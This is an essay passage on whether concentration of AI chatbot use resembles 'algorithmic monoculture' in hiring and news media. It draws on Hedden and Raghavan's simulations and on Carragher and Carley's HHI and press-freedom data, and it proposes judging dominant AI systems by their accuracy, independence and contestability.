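Hedden and Raghavan conclude that "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone who makes a certain type of decision uses the same algorithm, is less harmful than its critics suppose. But their main example is hiring, and some of their replies to those critics work less well for AI answers.

The most common objection to a shared algorithm is that a person it rejects has nowhere else to go. Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms use the same ranking. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because only one firm can hire the top candidate and the next firm has to choose somebody else.

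AI answers aren't scarce in this way, because giving one person a correct answer doesn't use it up. Every chatbot can also cite the same newspaper and ignore another. Hedden and Raghavan's example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, is a closer comparison. They accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people there, but they expect competition to reduce the effect, since few viewers would watch a ceremony that repeated the previous one. Chatbots are under less pressure to differ, because about four in five users of AI apps use only one and so have nothing to compare it with.

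Hedden and Raghavan find that gaming provides arguments both for and against a shared algorithm. A shared algorithm gives everyone a single target, and publishers are already changing their strategies to win AI citations. A trick that worked on a dominant system would reach most of the public. But with several algorithms, tricking one can be easier than improving enough to do well on all of them.

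The objection that a shared algorithm wastes information is stronger. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms used imperfect estimates of quality to hire from 1,000 candidates. Firms with independent estimates chose better than firms that all used the same estimate. But firms did best when they all used the average of the independent estimates, because every decision then drew on all the firms' information.

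By this reasoning, a monopoly chatbot that combined several independently developed models might be more accurate than a set of competing chatbots, even though the market's HHI would be 10,000. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical, since someone has to pay for the separate data and models. A company without competitors might see little reason to.

Perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it may stop people from trying new things. Suppose an illness has two treatments and everybody takes the one with the better record so far. If the more effective treatment has an unlucky start, people may abandon it and never discover their mistake. In simulations of 1,000 successive choices between two options, this failure was less common when people belonged to separate groups that did not see each other's results. Hedden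 and Raghavan also prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups always have the advantage. For example, if each of five groups had an independent 20% chance of abandoning the more effective treatment, all five would do so only 0.03% of the time.

The proof assumes that one person's choice does not limit anyone else's. This holds for most advice people seek from chatbots but not for hiring, so the objection should be stronger for chatbots than for hiring algorithms. The objection is weaker if the dominant system sometimes recommends options whose merits are uncertain, or if enough people ignore its advice. A disadvantage of separate groups is that somebody must eventually combine their results before everyone can benefit.

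None of the objections that Hedden and Raghavan examine is about capture. Combining ten models into one product might solve the problem of lost information, but one company would still control the answers. Hedden and Raghavan do point out, in favour of a single algorithm, that bias is easier to find when every outcome depends on one ranking than when it depends on the interaction of several rankings.

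### A dominant leader that isn't a warning sign

Online news is more concentrated in the UK than in Türkiye. Carragher and Carley give an HHI by owner of 1,877 for the UK and 1,360 for Türkiye, so only the UK exceeds the American threshold. Yet they identified 215 owners in the UK and 26 in Türkiye.

The BBC explains the difference. It has 40% of the British news traffic with an identified owner, which alone contributes 1,600 points to the HHI. Leaving out the BBC and recalculating the other owners' shares gives an HHI of about 770, equivalent to 13 equal-sized owners. British readers therefore have one very large source and a wide choice of others.

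Türkiye's lower figure is not evidence that its news is more independent. The HHI would stay the same if all the owners relied on one government for contracts or licences and avoided the same stories.

The BBC has a great deal of potential power. Kennedy and Prat's estimate of its attention share, 34%, gives a power index of 0.52. In the worst case, the BBC could turn a 76–24 election result into a tie. But an impartial broadcaster and a propaganda channel with the same audience would have the same index.

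Carragher and Carley's data show how much this distinction matters. For 122 countries, they compared press freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders with the share of news traffic that went to two kinds of outlet.

| Type of outlet | Rank correlation between traffic share and press freedom |
|---|---|
| State-controlled | −0.28 |
| Independent public service | +0.28 |
| Both types combined | −0.06 |

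The combined traffic share of these outlets alone gives almost no information about press freedom. The separate correlations call for some caution because they partly result from how the outlets are classified. Outlets are classified as state-controlled partly on the basis of their editorial autonomy, and countries where the state controls editors are likely to have low press freedom scores. Also, only 20 of the countries had independent public outlets in the data.

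A large, reliable source can also be useful because so many people use it. It can give people a common set of facts to argue about and save them the work of checking dozens of websites. For some questions, such as when voter registration closes, a variety of answers has no benefit.

### Accuracy, independence and contestability

In American merger law, a high HHI is grounds for presuming that a merger would harm competition, though the companies can rebut that presumption. A similar approach would suit AI systems. A large share would not prove harm, but it would be a reason to ask a company for evidence that its system is accurate, that nobody can manipulate the answers for their own benefit, and that people can challenge the system or stop using it.

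Accuracy determines whether greater concentration helps or harms the average user. Suppose ChatGPT has 46% of users and gives wrong answers 10% of the time, while all other systems do so 20% of the time. The average error rate is about 15%, and a ChatGPT monopoly would reduce it to 10%. If the error rates were reversed, a monopoly would raise the average from about 15% to 20%. The HHI would rise from about 3,090 to 10,000 in both cases. Market shares don't measure accuracy, so a regulator would have to test the answers, as researchers have done with questions about voting.

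An HHI calculated by owner gives some information about independence, but it doesn't measure pressure from a government or an advertiser on companies with different owners. The State Media Monitor, the source of Carragher and Carley's labels for state media, grades news outlets on their ownership and governance, funding, and editorial autonomy. Much the same criteria would work for an AI company: who can order a change to its AI's answers, who pays for the service, and whether staff can refuse an improper instruction.

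Contestability is the easiest of these qualities to infer from market shares, but only from changes over time. For example, ChatGPT's share of website visits has fallen since 2024, which would be unlikely if its users couldn't leave. The HHI for a single month can be the same whether a company has just won its customers or has locked them in.

A chatbot is also harder to challenge than the BBC. The BBC's reports are public, so rivals and critics can read what its audience reads and object to it. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, who asked because they didn't know the answer.
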